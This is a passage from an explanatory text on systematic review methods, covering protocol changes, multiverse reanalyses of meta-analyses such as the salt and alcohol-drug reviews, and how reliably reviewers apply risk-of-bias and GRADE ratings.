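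The best evidence that a reporting rule works comes from Cochrane, which checks compliance. Since 2008 it has required authors to report changes from the protocol, and since September 2013 its editors have screened new reviews to check that these changes are documented and justified. Before the rule, 4 of Kirkham's 64 altered reviews (6%) explained the alteration. In Siebert's sample from 2018, Cochrane authors disclosed 57% of their changes and other authors 4%. For major changes, such as adding or dropping a primary outcome, the figures were 71% and 4%. Enforcement may not explain all of this very large difference, because Kirkham counted reviews while Siebert counted changes, and Cochrane authors differ from others in training and support. Jia and colleagues found no such gap for journal rules on citing systematic reviews, but those rules may go unenforced.

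Registers lack enforcement too. All 125 light therapy reviews registered in PROSPERO had appeared in journals, but the site still listed 90 as ongoing. Researchers who followed up registered reviews about pain in 2019 found that half had not been published and that most had an inaccurate status. A reader who finds a review listed as ongoing therefore cannot tell whether its authors are still working, have finished, or have given up, perhaps because they disliked the results.

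Reporting also remains patchy. Of the 96 reviews in Tricco's sample, 63 did not list the studies they had excluded, so readers could not check those decisions, and 39 did not assess publication bias where they should have. Only 53 of the 285 light therapy reviews (18.5%) rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE. The new PROSPERO form has a field for how reviewers plan to rate certainty, which may remind more of them to do it.

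### Better reporting and better conduct

Enforcement improved disclosure in Cochrane reviews much more clearly than it reduced changes to the plans. In Siebert's samples, 54.6% of Cochrane reviews had changed their question or study types, compared with 67.0% of other reviews. The interval for this difference runs from 1.3 points in favour of the other reviews to 26 points in favour of Cochrane, so the difference may be due to chance. Cochrane authors seem to depart from their plans nearly as often as other authors but disclose it far more often.

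Disclosing a skipped step does not make up for skipping it. *Neurophysiological and Psychophysical Biomarkers for Predicting Spinal Cord Stimulation Treatment Response* lists seven deviations from its protocol. The reviewers did not contact investigators for missing data because they lacked time. They did not pool the results or produce the formal GRADE tables they had planned, and they explain that the registration form wrongly said they would look only for unpublished studies. The report is commendably open, and readers can see exactly what is missing from the review.

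Reviews with registered protocols tend to have better methods, but careful teams are also more likely to register. Siebert and colleagues found that lower-quality reviews more often had changes from their protocols, and more often had unreported ones. They measured quality with AMSTAR 2, a 16-item checklist of review methods. Part of that link comes from the checklist itself, because one item covers whether the authors wrote a protocol beforehand and justified departures from it.

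AMSTAR 2 also missed problems that the comparison with protocols had found. Siebert and colleagues gave all 97 Cochrane reviews the highest rating, although the review authors had made 35 major changes to their plans and left 10 of them unreported. Only one person rated each review, and one of the two raters worked at a Cochrane centre.

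## Reanalysis: how far the reviewers' choices change the result

Even reviewers who follow their protocol exactly first have to decide what to put in it, and other careful reviewers might decide differently. Researchers measure how much these decisions affect the result by repeating a review's calculations with different choices.

Suppose four trials compare a drug with a placebo and count the patients who relapse. The risk ratio is the share of treated patients who relapse divided by the share of placebo patients who do. Analysts pool its logarithm, because on that scale halving and doubling the risk are equally far from zero, the value for no difference. The log risk ratios in trials 1 to 4 are −0.4, −0.3, 0.0 and +0.1. Relapses were about a third less common with the drug in trial 1 and about 11% more common in trial 4.

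Each trial has a standard error of 0.15, so all four have equal weight and the pooled estimate is a plain average. Its standard error is 0.15 divided by the square root of the number of trials. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives z, and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as statistically significant.

| Trials pooled | Pooled log risk ratio | Standard error | z | Significant? |
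|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | −0.15 | 0.075 | −2.0 | Yes |
| Without trial 1 | −0.07 | 0.087 | −0.8 | No |
| Without trial 4 | −0.23 | 0.087 | −2.7 | Yes |
| All four, random effects | −0.15 | 0.119 | −1.3 | No |

A rule that trials must last at least 12 weeks might exclude trial 1, and a rule against trials in teenagers might exclude trial 4. Neither rule refers to results, and both would look reasonable in a protocol. The last row uses all four trials but allows the true effect to vary between them, which also changes the conclusion.

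Reviewers can select one or more of the four trials in 15 ways. Under the fixed-effect model, six of these selections show a significant benefit and none shows a significant harm. A reviewer could therefore choose trials to promote the drug or to dismiss it, but not to prove it dangerous.

### Ten reviews of salt

The World Health Organization advises adults to eat less than 2 grams of sodium a day. Supporters argue that salt raises blood pressure and with it the risk of strokes and heart attacks. Opponents argue that very low intakes may also be harmful. *Why do we think we know what we know?* (Trinquart, Johns and Galea, 2016) examines how the two sides use the evidence.

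They collected 269 reports, published between 1978 and 2014, on whether eating less salt prevents cardiovascular disease or death. The reports included 68 primary studies, 14 systematic reviews and 11 guidelines, and the other 176 were comments, letters and narrative reviews. Two of the team classified each report by its conclusion and judged that 54% supported reducing salt across the population, 33% contradicted it and 13% were inconclusive.

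The team then modelled which reports cited which, allowing for publication year, type of report and journal impact factor. The odds of citing a report with the same conclusion were 1.51 times the odds of citing one with a different conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 1.65). If authors had a 15% chance of citing a report they disagreed with, they would have about a 21% chance of citing one they agreed with. Conclusions mattered much less than the type of report, since the odds of citing a primary study were almost ten times the odds of citing a comment or letter.

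Unlike Gøtzsche's counts, this method treats both camps alike and needs no judgement about which side is right. But the model did not allow for self-citation, which Trinquart and colleagues accept may explain part of the pattern. People in this field seldom change sides or work with opponents (only about one co-authorship in six joined authors with different positions), so authors who cite themselves are usually citing their own camp. Trinquart and colleagues also did not check whether authors cited a report to support or attack it. If authors mostly cited the other camp to criticise it, 1.51 understates how selectively they looked for support.

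Systematic reviews are meant to prevent selective citation. Ten teams had done them on salt, including 48 primary studies between them. If one team had included a study, the chance that another had too was only 27.0% (interval 20.3% to 33.7%). For randomised trials, it was 15.0% (7.2% to 22.9%).

Dates do not fully explain the disagreement. An early review cannot include a later study, but even among studies already available when they searched, the teams included between 12% and 48%. The teams' choices also matched their conclusions. For the primary studies that agreed with each group of reviews, the next table shows how many that group included and how many the other reviews included.

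| Conclusion of the reviews | Share of agreeing studies they included | Share other reviews included |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive (4 reviews) | 43.7% | 23.0% |
| Contradictory (3 reviews) | 41.5% | 14.4% |
| Inconclusive (3 reviews) | 89.7% | 5.3% |

This pattern would appear whether or not reviewers picked studies to suit their views, because their conclusions depend on the studies they include. In the four-trial example, a reviewer who drops trial 1 for any reason will find no clear effect and will also have a less favourable list of trials than the other reviewers. The table therefore shows that reviewers' conclusions are associated with the studies they include, but not whether their views influenced which studies they chose.

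The reviewers may also have asked different questions. About 35% of the studies covered the general population and 17% covered patients with heart failure. Some measured deaths from any cause, others strokes or heart disease. A review of strokes in the general population and a review of deaths among heart-failure patients could both be complete and share no studies. Trinquart and colleagues think the disagreement goes beyond such differences, and the low figure for randomised trials suggests that study design alone does not explain it. But they do not report how often teams agreed when they asked the same question, which is the comparison needed to settle the matter.

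The three reviews that reached no conclusion are evidence for the innocent explanation. They show by far the largest gap in the table, but few people have a career interest in defending inconclusive studies. These teams more likely asked a narrower question that those studies happened to address.

In *The salt wars described but not explained*, a commentary published in the journal, the Sydney salt researcher Bruce Neal accepts that the two camps publish and cite as Trinquart and colleagues describe. He objects that they did not assess the quality of the research that each camp cites. If one side's studies are better, reviewers who exclude weak studies will rightly end up with mostly that side's studies. He adds that a debate can be polarised without real scientific uncertainty, and gives climate change as an example. Neal is a party to the dispute, since he believes that cutting salt would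 improve health and declared that he chaired the Australian division of World Action on Salt and Health. His point about quality still holds, but applying it would require the two camps to agree on which studies are weak.

### Thousands of versions of one review

The salt reviews differed in many ways at once, so they don't show how much any single choice mattered. A multiverse analysis keeps the question and the pool of studies fixed and runs every defensible combination of choices. *Visualizing vastness* explains that this lets readers compare the author's preferred estimate with the range that others could have reached. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that without this range, readers see only one analysis or a few, which may not represent the rest.

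Nalmefene and naltrexone are similar drugs for people who drink too much. No trial had compared them directly, so reviewers compared them indirectly, using trials of each drug against placebo. Two published reviews disagreed. One, funded by nalmefene's manufacturer, compared a subgroup of the nalmefene patients with all the naltrexone patients and found nalmefene better. The other found no significant difference.

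Palpacuer, Hammas and colleagues (2019), who also wrote the second review, examined how far such choices could move the result in *Vibration of effects from diverse inclusion/exclusion criteria and analytical choices*. They gathered nine trials of nalmefene and 51 of naltrexone and listed 12 choices a reviewer would have to make, including whether to admit unpublished trials, trials shorter than 12 weeks, and trials in patients with psychiatric illness. Ten of the choices had two options and two had three, which gives 2¹⁰ × 3² = 9,216 versions of the review.

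The effect sizes, measured in standard deviations, ranged from 0.37 in favour of nalmefene to 0.31 in favour of naltrexone. Without the most extreme 1% at each end, they ranged from 0.29 in favour of one drug to 0.29 in favour of the other. Nalmefene was significantly better in 425 of the 9,216 versions and naltrexone in 616. The other 8,175 (89%) showed no significant difference. A reviewer who favoured either drug could therefore have written a respectable protocol under which it came out significantly better.

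Some of the 9,216 versions are poor. Statisticians would object, for instance, to a fixed-effect model when the trials' results clearly differ. Palpacuer and colleagues removed the versions with that fault and got almost the same range. They also concede that two versions with opposite results do not contradict each other if their inclusion criteria mean they address different questions. They tried to avoid choices that would change the question, but admit that this is a matter of judgement.

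The choices mattered much less when the team compared each drug with a placebo. Nalmefene did better than placebo in every version, and significantly better in 67%. Naltrexone did better than placebo in 93.5% of versions, and placebo was not significantly better in any of the rest. Reviewers' choices reversed only the comparison between two similar drugs, where the true difference is probably close to zero. Chance also contributes to the spread. Half of the versions used 16 trials or fewer, and small selections from the same pool will give different averages even if every trial measures the same effect.

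The 12 choices may not be the only ones that matter. Reviewers also choose which document to take each trial's results from. Palpacuer and colleagues cite an earlier study of gabapentin, a pain drug, in which the pooled result showed the drug to be effective or ineffective depending on whether the data came from published papers, study reports or individual patients' records.

Deciding which choices to list also takes judgment. The team had registered a plan, but after seeing what the trials reported, they added a type of outcome and lowered the cut-off for treatment length from five months to three. They disclosed both changes.

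### Reading the spread

Some psychologists use the ratio of a person's index finger to their ring finger as a marker of exposure to testosterone before birth. In 2003 a study of 50 men found that the ratio correlated with variation in a gene that affects the body's response to testosterone. Later studies mostly failed to confirm this, and two meta-analyses found no correlation. Other authors still cited the 2003 study about 150 times after the meta-analyses appeared. In an earlier citation count, 80% of the articles that cited it treated it as sound evidence, and 70% mentioned no other study of the question.

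Voracek, Kossmeier and Tran (2019), in *Which Data to Meta-Analyze, and How?*, updated the evidence to 31 samples with 10,183 people. A reviewer might include only samples that resemble the original one in sex, age, health, ethnicity, method of measurement or publication status. For each of these six features, a reviewer can accept samples that match the original, samples that don't, or both. This gives 3⁶ = 729 possible selections, but most contain fewer than two samples or duplicate another selection. The team analysed the usable ones for the right hand (85), the left hand (62) and the difference between the hands (52). They ran each in eight ways, using two scales and four statistical models, for 1,592 versions in total.

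A specification curve plots the estimates from smallest to largest, with their confidence intervals, and marks underneath which choices produced each one. A reader can check where the curve crosses zero and whether the significant results share a choice. Here the curve stayed close to zero. Significant results in the expected direction came from 56 of 680 versions for the right hand (8.2%), 6 of 496 for the left hand (1.2%) and 4 of 416 for the difference (about 1%, though the article misprints it as 2.7%).

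If there were no correlation, any single version would have a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the expected direction. The 8.2% is higher, but it isn't necessarily evidence of a correlation, because the versions overlap and one lucky sample can make dozens of them significant together. To allow for this, Voracek and colleagues simulated the evidence 1,000 times with a true correlation of zero and ran every version on each simulation. The real curve stayed within the band that contained 95% of the simulated curves.

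Most of the significant versions pooled only a few samples, and many weighted small and large studies equally. No competent meta-analyst would do both, but Voracek and colleagues point out that narrative reviewers do something very similar when they discuss a handful of studies as if all were equally informative. This may help explain why the 2003 study remained popular.

Three mistakes are easy to make when reading such results:

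- **Treating the share of significant versions as a probability.** That 89% of the alcohol versions found no significant difference does not mean there is an 89% chance that the drugs are equal. The analyst chose the list, and adding a choice that hardly matters doubles the number of versions without adding any evidence. The 9,216 versions used only 3,856 different sets of trials.
- **Averaging the versions.** Voracek and colleagues advise looking at the dominant pattern instead, since many versions are near copies of one another.
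- **Giving every version equal credit.** Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) argues that some of the disagreement between versions comes from statistical models whose assumptions the data violate, and that analysts should test those assumptions and discard the models that fail.

A list can also include choices that few reviewers would make. *Sex Differences in Piaget's Water Level Tasks*, a preregistered multiverse meta-analysis, uses nine features to select studies, including the sex of the first author. Selecting by author sex is a reasonable way to look for biased researchers, but hardly anyone would leave out a study for that reason, so including such versions may make it seem that reviewers have more choice than they really do.

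A multiverse analysis can also show that reviewers' choices could not have reversed a finding. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* included 192 versions that pooled more than one study. Of these, 135 (70%) found a significant negative correlation and none found a significant positive one, so a reviewer's choices could have made the result non-significant but not significantly positive.

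A wide spread shows that reviewers had room to choose their result, but not that they used it, because a reviewer who picked an extreme version on purpose would publish the same numbers as one who arrived at it honestly. The manufacturer-funded review favoured the manufacturer's drug, which is a reason for suspicion, but one case proves little. Many reviews would give better evidence. If the results of reviewers with a stake in the answer repeatedly fell at the favourable end of the range while the others spread out evenly, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Registering a protocol commits reviewers to one version, although they may already know roughly where in the range its result will fall.

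### Overlapping meta-analyses

Readers seldom see a multiverse, but they often find several reviews of the same question. Siontis, Hernandez-Boussard and Ioannidis (2013), in *Overlapping meta-analyses on the same topic*, took a random sample of 73 meta-analyses of treatments published in 2010 and searched for others on the same topics. Forty-nine (67%) had at least one other, not counting updates of the same Cochrane review, and one topic had 13. *Overlapping network meta-analyses on the same topic* gives a higher figure, 68 of 88 (77%), for network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once.

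The number of meta-analyses grew from 334 in 1991 to 5,861 in 2011. John Ioannidis, who worked on both the 2013 survey and the alcohol study, titled his 2016 article *The mass production of redundant, misleading, and conflicted systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. Some repetition is useful, because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes. But Siontis and colleagues compared 20 pairs of overlapping meta-analyses, and in 13 of them the newer one added no new outcome. They also worry that authors adopt unusual inclusion criteria to make their review look original enough to publish, rather than for reasons related to the treatment.

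Eleven of the overlapping meta-analyses asked whether statins prevent an irregular heartbeat after heart surgery. The teams had similar inclusion criteria, yet none included every randomised trial available at the time, and five of the 11 missed three or more. In this case the missing trials made almost no difference. The earliest meta-analysis was inconclusive, and the other ten all found a large, significant benefit. Three included the same eight trials and got the same result.

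The statin reviewers could have left out a few trials without changing their conclusion because nearly every selection of trials gave a result in the same direction. The conclusion could still be wrong because the teams mostly relied on the same trials and would have repeated any bias in them. The 11 results were also not independent, since later teams could have read the earlier reviews, although the three meta-analyses published in 2012 each cited only two to four of the eight earlier ones.

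Reviewers are more likely to disagree when the effect is small or the studies conflict. Voracek and colleagues describe a dispute about whether people with larger brains score higher on intelligence tests. A 2005 meta-analysis found a substantial correlation, and a 2015 meta-analysis of many more studies found a noticeably smaller one. In 2017 another team reanalysed the 2015 data, changing only the inclusion criteria, and found a larger correlation again.

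Inclusion criteria may often affect a review's result more than the choice of statistical model does. Voracek and colleagues cite an analysis of reviews of depression screening in which early decisions, especially about which studies to include, changed the results more than the later modelling did. Studies of primary data have sometimes found the reverse, so the question is open.

Overlapping reviews are a poor test of how much reviewers' choices matter, because the teams start at different times, choose their own questions and can read one another's work. Research on primary data has a cleaner design, in which several teams analyse the same data set independently. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, cite examples from social psychology, brain imaging and sociology in which teams reached different results because of defensible choices rather than mistakes. Giving several review teams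 the same question on the same day would remove most of the differences that make the salt reviews hard to interpret.

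## Agreement studies of risk-of-bias and GRADE ratings

Two teams that include the same trials can still reach different conclusions, because they also have to decide how far to trust each trial. A reviewer who cannot exclude an unwelcome trial can rate it as badly done instead. In the four-trial example, a team that pools only trials at low risk of bias loses the significant benefit if it rates trial 1 as high risk, just as it would if it excluded trial 1 for being too short. Reviewers can set a rule about trial length in advance, in the protocol, but they usually rate a trial's risk of bias with its results in front of them.

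Reviewers limit this freedom by using standard rating tools and writing down their reasons. The tools help only if different people give roughly the same ratings with them, and if poorly rated trials are less reliable.

### The five domains of RoB 2

Cochrane reviewers used to choose among many scales and checklists. As *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* recounts, Cochrane's methods groups began work on a new approach in 2005, and Cochrane introduced its own tool in 2008. The current version, RoB 2, covers five ways in which a randomised trial can go wrong:

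1. **Randomisation process.** Reviewers check that the allocation was random and that the staff enrolling patients could not predict it. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the migraine drug may save the place for someone with milder attacks.
2. **Deviations from the intended treatment.** Patients or staff who know the allocation may act on it, for instance by adding other painkillers in the placebo group. The questions differ depending on whether the review is about the effect of being assigned the drug or of actually taking it.
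3. **Missing outcome data.** If patients whose attacks continue stop returning their diaries, the remaining diaries flatter the drug.
4. **Measurement of the outcome.** Patients who know they are taking the real drug may report less pain. Knowing the allocation can hardly change a count of deaths.
5. **Selection of the reported result.** Investigators who measured pain on three scales may have published only the best one.

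*Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool* describes the "signalling questions" that reviewers answer about a trial in each domain before rating that domain as low risk, some concerns or high risk. *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport* sets out how they combine the five ratings. A trial is at low risk overall only if every domain is, and at high risk if any domain is or if several domains raise some concerns.

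Reviewers are supposed to rate each outcome separately, since a trial may count deaths reliably but measure pain badly. Minozzi (2022) found that many reviews gave each trial a single rating instead, and that low-quality reviews were more likely to do so.

ROBINS-I is the equivalent tool for non-randomised studies. Reviewers compare each study with an ideal randomised trial of the same question. The main extra concern is confounding, because people who choose a drug may differ from those who do not. Ratings run from low to critical risk of bias.

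### How GRADE works

RoB 2 applies to one result from one trial, while GRADE applies to all the evidence on one outcome. Reviewers who use GRADE go through four steps:

1. They start at a level that depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials begins as high, as Meader (2014) explains, and evidence from observational studies begins as low.
2. They lower the level for any of five reasons: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistency between their results, indirectness (the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question), imprecision, and publication bias. Each reason can cost one level or two.
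3. They may raise the level, mainly for observational evidence, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect and not created it.
4. They report the result as high, moderate, low or very low certainty.

Suppose the pooled migraine trials show fewer attacks, and the evidence starts at high certainty. One reviewer takes off a level because many patients guessed which pill they had, takes off another because the trials conflict, and reports low certainty. A colleague who thinks differences in dose explain the conflict takes off only the first level and reports moderate certainty.

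Such differences matter to patients. According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, guideline panels consider the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, then decide on recommendations by a separate process. Certainty is one of the factors that determine whether a recommendation is strong or weak, according to *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011). *High quality of the evidence for medical and other health-related interventions* (2016) found that high ratings were uncommon in Cochrane reviews.

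### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters who judge at random will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people rate 100 trials. They agree that 40 are low risk and 20 are high risk, so they agree on 60%. They disagree on the other 40, and each is the harsher rater on 20 of those. Each has therefore rated 60 trials low and 40 high, so by chance they would agree on 52% of trials (0.6 × 0.6 = 36% rated low by both, plus 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% rated high by both). Kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17.

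A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values up to 0.20 are usually called slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above that almost perfect. The labels are only a convention, and "fair" is generous, because two raters with that level of agreement would often give a reader different impressions of the same evidence.

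Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all trials get the same rating. If two raters both call 90 of 100 trials low risk, and each calls a different five of the remaining ten high risk, they agree on 90% of trials. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. It is therefore best to read kappa alongside the percentage agreement.

### Ratings of the same trials on the first Cochrane tool

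*Risk of bias versus quality assessment of randomised controlled trials* (Hartling, Ospina and colleagues, 2009) tested the original Cochrane tool on 163 trials in children. Two reviewers rated each trial independently. They worked at the same institution, had practised on a few trials together, and could consult one of the tool's developers. Even so, their weighted kappa for the overall rating, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.41). Raters chose the tool's middle rating, then called "unclear", for 96 of the trials.

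Other studies have compared ratings of trials that appear in more than one Cochrane review. The teams rated these trials for their own reviews and did not know that anyone would compare the ratings. *Inter-review agreement of risk-of-bias judgments varied in Cochrane reviews* (Könsgen, Barcot and colleagues, 2020) covered 376 trials in 53 reviews about tobacco. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covered 78 trials in 26 reviews about high blood pressure. The table gives kappa and percentage agreement where available.

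| Domain of the first tool | Hartling and colleagues: two raters, one team | Könsgen and colleagues: different reviews | Yao and colleagues: different reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | 0.74 | 0.63 (80%) | 24% |
| Concealment of allocation | 0.50 | 0.51 (75%) | 24% |
| Blinding, as a single item | 0.35 | 0.19 (52%) | – |
| Blinding of patients and staff | – | 40% | 47% |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | – | 0.43 (67%) | 95% |
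| Incomplete outcome data | 0.32 | 0.15 (64%) | 75% |
| Selective reporting | 0.13 | 42% | 79% |

Hartling's team thought that raters agreed where they could look up the answer and disagreed where they had to judge whether a flaw mattered. The tobacco reviews fit this pattern, but the blood-pressure reviews do not. The blood-pressure review teams agreed on random sequence generation, supposedly the easiest item, for only 12 of 51 trials. For 30 of the other 39, one team rated the risk unclear and another rated it high. This sample is small and comes from one area of medicine, so it does not overturn the pattern, but agreement evidently depends on who is rating and what they are rating.

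The largest comparison, *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomised controlled trials* (Bertizzolo, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2019), covered 1,604 trials that appeared in more than one Cochrane review. Agreement ranged from 57% for incomplete outcome data to 81% for random sequence generation. The team then read the reviewers' written reasons for half of the trials. In 65% to 90% of disagreements, depending on the domain, reviewers had the same information but interpreted it differently. Often the trial report stated only that patients were "randomised", which some reviewers accepted and others did not. Extra information, usually obtained by writing to the trial's authors, explained 24% of disagreements about random sequence generation and a far smaller share in most other domains. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, found that disagreements most often arose because reviewers had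 taken different information from the same report.

Most disagreements in the 1,604 trials were between neighbouring ratings. Only 8 of the 273 disagreements about the random sequence were between low and high risk, compared with 190 of the 578 (a third) about incomplete outcome data. A reviewer's opinion of the treatment has the most room to influence judgements like whether dropouts have distorted a result.

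Teams seem to apply their own standards fairly consistently. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* found that only 34 of 729 reviews had given different ratings to trials with the same written explanation. This is mildly reassuring, because a team that is harsh to every trial does not favour either side. But the check would miss a reviewer who writes a harsher explanation for a trial he dislikes.

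Reviewers outside the original team may apply quite different standards. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two people re-rated 109 physical therapy trials without seeing the ratings in the Cochrane reviews. Their agreed ratings matched the Cochrane ones hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02 for the overall judgement. One camp in the salt dispute may have the better studies, as Bruce Neal argued, but two groups of reviewers using the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool might well disagree about which studies those are.

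### Training and written instructions

The signalling questions in RoB 2 were meant to make judgements less subjective, but raters agreed little in the first tests. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four people rate one outcome from each of 70 trials. Kappa was 0.16 for the overall judgement, 0.45 for the randomisation process, and 0.04 for deviations from the intended treatment when raters assessed the effect of assignment. Rating each outcome took an average of 28 minutes, about three times as long as Hartling's reviewers needed with the first tool.

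Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, tried writing instructions for a single review, on cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, four raters agreed less than expected by chance (kappa −0.15). The team then wrote a document explaining how to answer each signalling question for the review's patients and treatment. With the document, kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the remaining 11. The time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41, though the practice round and the writing had taken about 40 hours.

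This is encouraging, but the raters had also had more practice by then, and there was no comparison group working without the document. Instructions that one team writes for itself also don't help it agree with other teams. But a team that finishes its instructions before rating the trials commits itself to a standard, much as a protocol commits it to inclusion criteria.

Some recent teams report much better agreement. The review of health programmes in professional sport reports a kappa of 0.91 between its two raters. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2025 evaluation of AI appraisal, human reviewers also rated 40 trials that already had RoB 2 ratings from Cochrane reviews. The new overall ratings matched Cochrane's in 17 of the 20 trials assessed for the effect of assignment to treatment. For the other 20, assessed for the effect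 of actually taking the treatment, both sets of reviewers rated every trial high risk, so the ratings agreed perfectly but could not help a reader tell better trials from worse ones. The two sets also differed on individual domains. Cochrane had rated outcome measurement low risk in 32 of the 40 trials, and the new reviewers did so in only 20.

There is less evidence on ROBINS-I. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* cites a kappa of 0.52 from one sample of studies for ROBINS-I and the older Newcastle-Ottawa Scale. In another sample, researchers compared reviewers' Newcastle-Ottawa ratings with those of the studies' own authors, and kappa ranged from −0.06 to 0.15. The article concludes that reliability depends heavily on the studies, the topic and probably the reviewers, and that testing before a tool's release is likely to be inadequate.

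### Agreement on GRADE

The best result for GRADE comes from people involved with it. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues gave 10 research students and 15 members of the GRADE working group two training exercises, then had each person rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Using GRADE raised the reliability for two raters from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. Combining three or four raters raised it further, but discussing the ratings in pairs did not.

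The students did nearly as well as the members, which counts in the system's favour. The order of the ratings is a weakness because everyone applied GRADE on a second look at the same evidence, which may account for some of the gain.

A US government programme that commissions systematic reviews uses a version of GRADE, and its own test gave much worse results. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2013) reports that experienced reviewers can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. In the longer report, *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2012), 22 reviewers graded 10 bodies of evidence on drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis. Agreement on the overall grade was 0.20 on a scale similar to kappa. For evidence from randomised trials, agreement was good on directness (0.73) and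 risk of bias (0.67) but poor on precision (0.23). After the reviewers settled their differences in pairs, agreement between pairs on the overall grade was still only 0.24.

Differences in the evidence each team graded probably explain much of the gap. Only one of the 10 American exercises included a meta-analysis, and reviewers reached substantial agreement on it. Like many real reviews, the hard cases mixed trials with observational studies, had one outcome measured in several ways, or seemed to show no difference between treatments. Less experienced reviewers agreed with one another on the final grade more often than experienced reviewers did.

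Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, graded the evidence in three of their own centre's reviews, with a different pair of raters for each. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.44 in a review of infant chest infections and 0.18 in one of pain relief for hip fracture. In a review of shoulder surgery, the pair agreed on 58% of the grades. Raters disagreed even on basic matters. Some gave any evidence, even a single study, at least a "low" and kept "very low" for cases with no evidence. Raters also found they could not judge precision without first deciding how large a benefit would matter to a patient, which reviewers do not normally settle in advance.

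Researchers disagree about which part of GRADE causes the most disagreement between raters. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* summarises several of these studies and describes imprecision as one of the most consistently applied reasons for downgrading evidence and indirectness as the most elusive, almost the opposite of what the American reviewers and Hartling's team found. It reports fair to substantial agreement on the overall grade in Cochrane reviews. Agreement can vary even within one small team. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a 2026 review of reviews, one author worked with three colleagues in turn, and their GRADE kappas were 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

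### Whether poorly rated trials are more biased

Raters can agree and still be wrong. One way to test their ratings is to compare trials rated as flawed with trials rated as sound in the same meta-analysis. These trials study roughly the same treatment, so if the ones rated as flawed regularly find larger benefits, the flaws are the likely reason.

Kenneth Schulz and colleagues published the best-known study comparing the results of trials with stronger and weaker methods in 1995. Trials that did not conceal the allocation, or did not report concealing it, found larger benefits than trials with proper concealment. Trials without double blinding also found larger benefits, though the difference was smaller. In 2018 Jelena Savović and colleagues made similar comparisons in a much larger set of trials, using Cochrane reviewers' ratings. They found that trials at high or unclear risk of bias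 from poor randomisation or blinding exaggerated benefits, but by less than in the 1995 study. In 2020 Helene Moustgaard and colleagues compared trials with and without blinding and found no average difference, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

Concealing the allocation therefore has better support than blinding. The small gaps in the later work may mean that the flaws have little effect, or that inaccurate ratings hid a real one. If flawed trials exaggerate the benefit by 20% and a quarter of the trials in each group are misrated, the "flawed" group is three-quarters flawed and the "sound" group is one-quarter flawed, so the gap between them shrinks to 10%.

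The overall risk-of-bias rating has weaker support than the rating for allocation concealment. In Hartling's 163 trials, the average effect size was 0.52 both for trials at high risk and for those at unclear risk, and 0.23 for those at low risk. But only six trials were at low risk, and the confidence interval for their average runs from −0.16 to 0.62, which includes 0.52. Risk-of-bias ratings don't protect against fabricated trials, because someone who fabricates a trial carefully can also report flawless methods.

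GRADE can be tested against its own definition, because a high rating is meant to signal that further research is unlikely to change the estimate. Gerald Gartlehner and his colleagues took Cochrane results with a high rating and asked reviewers to grade smaller portions of the same evidence. They checked whether the better-graded portions came closer to the final estimate, and found that the grades were poor predictors. The test covered only outcomes that had ended with a high rating, so it cannot show how well grades predict when the evidence stays uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "moderate" as a measured probability of being right.

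### Transparent judgement as a defence

Supporters of GRADE reply that it was never meant to make everyone agree. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* accepts that every step requires judgement and defends GRADE because it leaves those judgements open to scrutiny and debate. A reader who sees that a team took off one level for imprecision can disagree and put the level back, whereas old-style expert reviews gave no explicit rating to adjust. Berkman and colleagues take a similar view of their own poor results. They expect some disagreement to remain even among experienced reviewers, and want teams to document how they reached their grades.

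This argument is good as far as it goes, and Bertizzolo's study supports it, since the team could trace the causes of disagreement only because Cochrane reviewers had written down a reason for each rating. But the argument depends on someone reading those reasons. A doctor or journalist who sees only "low certainty" gets one team's opinion, and on Berkman's figures another competent team could easily have given a different rating. Readers who compare reviews face the same problem. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, a 2026 overview of reviews on swallowing problems after a stroke, discarded the published GRADE ratings and regraded every outcome because some teams might have been stricter than others.

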